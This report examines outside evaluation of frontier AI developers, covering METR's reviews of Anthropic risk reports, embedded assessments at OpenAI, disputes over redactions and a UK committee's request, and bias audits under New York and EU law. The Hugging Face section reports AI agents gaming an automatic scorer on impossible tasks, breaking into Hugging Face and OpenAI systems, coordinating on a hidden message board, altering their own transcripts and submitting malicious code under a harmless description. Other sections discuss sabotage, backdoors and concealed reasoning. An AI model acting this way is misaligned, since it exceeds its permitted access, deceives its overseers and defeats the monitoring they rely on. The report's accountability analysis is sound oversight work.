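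The risk also depends on the company using the model. The same agent is more dangerous in a company that reads little of its activity than in one that reads nearly all of it. METR therefore needed to examine the company's monitoring, security and use of agents together. METR says this allowed it to put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier work.

METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of tying it to releases. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations can interfere with release schedules, and an assessment on a fixed calendar avoids that conflict. It also covers periods when a company releases nothing but gives its internal agents more work.

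The disadvantage is that the result goes out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and a company could begin using a stronger model the day after the assessment window closed. METR has since carried out a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, and continues to test some models before release. The two kinds of work can support each other. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR used updated versions of the questionnaire answers OpenAI had given for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

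### Whether the companies had editorial control

When it announced the report, METR wrote that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but "had no editorial control". This is correct in the strict sense, because the agreements did not let any company veto the public report or rewrite a finding. OpenAI had more power over the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, when it could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public facts.

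A company that controls the evidence can weaken a conclusion without changing its wording. The companies could withhold any non-public fact about themselves, and METR lists no grounds they had to give. METR could still publish its overall judgement of the risk without these facts, but the judgement would look less well supported. METR's remedy was to note any redaction that it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, a decision it calls subjective. METR acknowledges that companies also removed supporting details that it did not consider relevant enough to note in the text.

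The companies' right to withdraw gave them even more power. A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of any non-public information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. This may have persuaded cautious companies to join, but the four that stayed may have been the ones with the least to hide. The public can't know whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report.

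METR also toned down the report without any company requiring it to. It depends on good relations with developers, and acknowledges that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report therefore gives little help to an investor or regulator who wants to know which of the four monitors its agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

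## METR's work inside Anthropic

METR first examined Anthropic's safety claims by reading documents. In August 2025, a few METR staff received a draft risk report and questioned the people who had written it. A year later, METR staff were inside the company studying unpublished data on how it trains its models. The public's access to evidence grew more slowly. Anthropic made no changes to METR's first review, but in November 2026 it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

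### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's pilot report of summer 2025 covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later disaster. For example, a model might hide a backdoor in code or poison its successor's training data. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

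According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the draft report on 20 August, along with Anthropic's planned redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also read a critique of the draft by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and had permission to discuss Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

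METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. To catch false answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single employee is unlikely to know about everything on the list.

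Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked follow-up questions, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The finding affected one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model trained under such pressure might learn to leave bad motives out of its reasoning. It could publish this criticism and say that Anthropic's private answers supported it without publishing the answers themselves.

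Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the removals affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified, and noted that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Of the redacted material, only the details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from each other and from earlier models were important to METR's assessment. These details included an estimate of the computing power behind Opus 4, which METR had to take on trust from Anthropic because it could not verify the figure directly. Readers had to rely on METR's judgment that this redaction was fair.

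METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's review before publication, but it asked for no changes. Anthropic had also been revising its own report in response to METR's comments. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. The revisions improved Anthropic's report, but readers did not get a list of the problems Anthropic had fixed.

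METR handled this better with Anthropic's early 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the February and March versions and told readers to prefer the first, because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. METR had again seen the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and that kind of evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

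METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

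In October 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

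The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the 2025 review, by contrast, the redacted details had supported Anthropic's case.

In all of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. An overly friendly reviewer would have done the same, so METR's criticisms are better evidence of its independence than its verdicts are. None of the reviews tested what happens when the evaluator thinks the risk is high and the company disagrees.

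### Employee-like access

While reviewing these reports, METR also tested some of Anthropic's models before release, with much less information. When it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had access through an interface and "a small amount of additional information" from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

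METR had already worked inside Anthropic once, in the monitoring exercise of March 2026. According to METR, the exercise lasted three weeks and involved one member of its staff.

In September, Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators this kind of access on a continuing basis. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wanted every frontier company to admit a team of embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei considered this essential for verifying any promise to slow AI development. He cited as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

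METR published its own approach to risk assessments on 14 October. It included a right to tell readers whether a company had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. It also gave them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

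Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and conclusions.

Other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. METR's terms may not have applied to reports by these organisations.

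The new terms also did not cover all of METR's own work. The misalignment review appeared five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to the work earlier. The reviewers did not have employee-like access, and Anthropic still had its veto.

### The assessment of November 2026

By the time of the announcement, METR staff had been working at Anthropic for two months, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI models help build better models, which then help even more, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. Outsiders can't easily measure the speedup because the strongest models may be unreleased and the company holds the records of how its staff use them.

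METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff time equalled about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

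Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Almost none of this would be available in a test before release.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. One public measurement supporting this conclusion was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to track AI capabilities. Bot Mutiny gives the following estimates, where 1.0 means no change in speed.

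| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 | Not given |

At 1.9 times its earlier speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in the year after October 2025 as it previously made in nearly two years. Possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 include that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated and that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain.

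Access to unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had barely changed. The scores for internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep rivals from using confidential details to speed up their own work.

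The redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research further. Readers learned that METR had found none that would clearly prevent more acceleration, but they could not examine its reasoning, such as how it had treated a possible shortage of computing power.

METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss in a table, and stated that the table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. This detailed statement showed that much more had been withheld than from the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which METR had reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. METR also acknowledged that some of the November redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

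### What METR learned from the private risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with the private version and the other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

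*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

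Anthropic's public statement was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR could notice this only because it had the private version. It could also tell readers about the discrepancy without revealing how Anthropic trains its models, so this part of the audit worked despite the redactions.

### The case for publishing evidence

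Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses and publishing what they find.

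Cotra gives three reasons for publishing detailed evidence. Companies find it legally and socially hard to share detailed safety methods privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Scientists outside the industry need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Published evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reports only that the risk is low, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or whether the company chose a friendly evaluator.

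Anthropic's reason for the November redactions conflicts with the first of these. Competitors learn from publications, and what they learn could help them train stronger models as well as safer ones. Figures on how a company divides its computing power could help a scientist check METR's estimate, but they could also help a rival plan its next model. Anthropic's concern is therefore partly about safety, since faster rivals would make it harder to slow the whole industry down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

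Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. She cites METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in, which described the methods but omitted the prompts and code. She believed a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

The November assessment fell far short of this. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement in weighing ambiguous evidence, which is what Cotra wanted to avoid. If the hidden evidence had been a single clear measurement, they would only have had to trust METR to report it honestly.

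Readers can still examine the AECI analysis themselves, and some drew conclusions from the public text. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as writing that, from her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### The UK committee's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment by 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Anthropic could instead justify each redaction individually.

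Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, gave one reason for all the redactions, which was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

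Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He wrote that the committee had to judge the risks to the country, and that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

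White did not explain in the letter why confidential disclosure to the parliamentary committee would be unsafe. Rivals would gain nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, since committee members do not work under the same controls as embedded evaluators, but White did not make that argument. White mentioned Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute but did not offer the institute the unredacted text either.

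Byrne's letter requested disclosure but cited no power to compel it. In the United States, the writer Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would test whether an elected body can obtain evidence that a company has already shown to an evaluator it chose.

### Objections to METR's role

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Anthropic had chosen METR and could end its access. Amodei's public pledge would make an abrupt withdrawal embarrassing, and the October terms prevent Anthropic from vetoing a report. But Anthropic can benefit from its power to withdraw access without using it. METR has acknowledged that, in its work with the four companies, the need for good relations affected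 how hard it resisted redactions.

Six people is also a small team for a company whose AI agents and staff produce far more activity than anyone could review. METR can choose narrow questions, as it did in November, but then it can't vouch for everything else in Amodei's pledge, such as the company's compliance with all its safety commitments.

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent and to hold no equity in the company, but would not exclude an evaluator whose friends work there.

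METR may also struggle to meet the test of operational independence, because it relies on developers for free use of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided this, so METR depends less on any one of them, but it could still lose free access if it fell out with the industry as a whole.

METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. METR called one of Anthropic's reports far from adequate, found flaws in the company's monitoring, and disagreed with its account of how fast research was accelerating. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own view.

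The main finding in November was a weaker test of METR's freedom to publish, because it suited Anthropic's public position. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and White's letter to the committee called METR's findings serious. METR was also able to publish its doubts about the early warning threshold, which were less welcome to Anthropic.

Even an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would need more than access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. A second evaluator could repeat the November assessment only if Anthropic gave it the same data.

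### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the resident examiners whom government supervisors place in large banks. Both are outsiders who spend long periods inside a company, see confidential records and talk to staff, so they can notice problems that would not appear in documents prepared for a visit.

Amodei's pledge copied bank examiners' presence in the building but not their legal authority. In the United States, federal bank supervisors examine banks under statute, whether or not the bank agrees. They can order a bank to change its practices and can fine it. METR can recommend changes and publish criticism, but if Anthropic ignores them, METR cannot refer the matter to anyone for enforcement.

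The public learns more from METR than it would from a bank examiner. Bank examination reports are normally confidential between the bank and its supervisor, whereas METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. But a bank supervisor receives all the evidence and can act on it, while no public authority is known to have received the unredacted version of METR's November assessment.

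## Outside investigators and assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders work on its premises under two kinds of terms. In the summer of 2026, it invited three researchers to study one incident, the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In November, it arranged for four organisations to assess how it trains and monitors its models. The three researchers had only six days and a fixed list of questions, but they could publish findings about an unreleased model, which at least one of the November assessors is not allowed to do.

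### Terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI requested the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and joined under contract to METR. METR was unpaid, as is usual for it, and the team used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

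The agreed scope contained seven questions. Three covered basic facts: which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether the cybersecurity test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. The other four covered what the agents did and in what order, whether they worked together, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner or whether its fixes would work.

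The first visit, at the end of July, lasted two days. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After each of the first two visits, the investigators raised questions about the data in a private report, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

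The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to research. They could read what the model had written at the time, but they could not run it again under different conditions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of the unreleased model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

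The investigators could check one set of records against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the share of activity the investigators could read was a little over 90%. This was a good test of completeness, although OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

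An auditor who relies on logs usually has to consider whether the company changed them. Here the investigators also had to consider whether the agents had. The agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot. The investigators found no sign that an agent had erased anything important, but they couldn't rule it out.

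The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

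An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests on the board. Training was outside the investigation's scope, so the investigators could report the remark but couldn't look into whether it explained the behavior.

### OpenAI's influence on the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to a redaction statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

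OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could remove what it disliked and refuse future access if it was unhappy with the result.

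The comment overstates OpenAI's formal power, since the agreed terms let the company redact non-public information but not rewrite findings. But almost all the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI could redact most of what supported the findings. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the second pressure. They knew their work might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders after an incident, and this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

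The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but it had already disclosed many details of the attack, including the secret message board, at a security conference three weeks earlier. The report was therefore a weak test of whether OpenAI would let outsiders publish damaging findings that it had not already disclosed.

### The November agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

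Apollo Research argued for deeper access that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A "checkpoint" is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The main terms of the four arrangements differ as follows:

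| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Readers and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | Six people for four months | Two public reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about faults in its training? | Model internals | Continuing collaboration | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings published along the way |
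| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | First of two planned assessments | OpenAI and the public, after redaction |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Public report on released models only; full findings to a board committee |

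Apollo is to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Under the publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

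METR's scope is limited to a single training run, but within the agreed access it can choose what to investigate and change direction as it learns more. The second planned assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had only preliminary agreement when OpenAI announced it.

Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's researchers will use its results to debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks the work closely resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but the public can expect less from it as a check on OpenAI than from an audit.

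The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If a dispute with the company's executives can't be settled, Transluce can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

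The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is severe. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and it can report any serious fault it finds there to the committee but not to the public. An internal-only model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Under Transluce's terms, Wijk and colleagues could not have published most of what they found.

### Interviews and the attestation rule

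Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

For example, Wijk and colleagues relied on one unnamed researcher when they published the remark about training agents to collaborate. Under the attestation rule, Apollo would first have to either ask OpenAI to confirm the remark or find the training data that proved it. If OpenAI refused and Apollo couldn't get the data, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation about training and hadn't received one, but not what the researcher had said.

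A rule like this is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published audit should not rest on informal remarks. It also gives OpenAI a chance to correct an error before it spreads. The right to report a refusal gives the company a reason to answer, since readers may draw their own conclusions from silence.

Information that only staff have is harder to use, since an assessor is unlikely to find documents that prove it. OpenAI may also learn from a request for attestation what an employee revealed, and in a small team it could guess which employee it was.

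OpenAI also has some control over whom Apollo speaks to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But under these terms, an employee can't raise a concern with Apollo without the company knowing. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR contact staff privately during the 2025 review of its sabotage report.

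### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees had a particular reason to be careful after 9 October, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR reported that Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner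 of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and OpenAI may still have objected to what Korbak shared or how. The dismissals therefore don't prove that OpenAI punishes staff for helping evaluators, but they do give staff a reason to hold back, because the person whose work involved the most contact with METR lost that job in a dispute at least partly about that contact. A colleague without an official role in an assessment would be even less sure what is allowed.

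An approved list could help, since the people on it would know they may talk. It would help more if OpenAI also told them which subjects they may discuss and promised not to punish honest mistakes. But the list makes informal conversations with assessors riskier for everyone else.

### Whether the terms meet Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who notices something odd in a log can search old messages or ask a colleague on another team, while most of the assessors would have to request information and know what to ask for.

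Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of that promise, but welcomes them because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI did not mention the promise and presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.

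A limited scope has advantages. A small team can answer a narrow question properly, whereas six people with access to the whole company might examine a great deal and establish little. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the assessors get deep access to sensitive tools and models that matter most for testing important safety claims. OpenAI also says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

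The Hugging Face investigation gives this argument some support. The investigators began with two days and a few hundred transcripts, and OpenAI supplied more when they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI did so voluntarily, while the whole industry was watching. A narrow scope is also much less of a problem when the evaluator picks the question, as METR can within its chosen training run, than when the company does.

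Apollo's agreement was in dispute within three weeks. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI now took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company had intended, and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions during talks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

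Chen's word "initial" allows for more access in the second stage. But if Meinke's description holds for the whole pilot, Apollo could address only part of its first claim, about what training rewards. It would have no evidence on whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in the records of agents at work, outside the training of any one model. Faisal quotes a memo in which Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". In early December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

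## Two audit laws in operation: hiring software in New York City and online platforms in the EU

An evaluator under contract sees what the company agrees to show. Two laws require independent audits every year. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software used in hiring and promotion, and the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the New York law, the public gets a short table of selection rates. Under the EU law, the public gets the auditor's report without its confidential parts, and regulators get the full text.

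### The bias audit in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

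Either the employer or the software's vendor hires and pays the auditor. The city's rules bar anyone from serving as auditor who was involved in developing, distributing or using the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The rules give the auditor no right of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

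The required calculation needs no access to the model. The auditor normally works from historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates, along with their sex and their race or ethnicity. For each group, the auditor divides the number selected by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool picks candidates for interview:

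| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median.

A common rule of thumb in American employment law is that a ratio below 0.80 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

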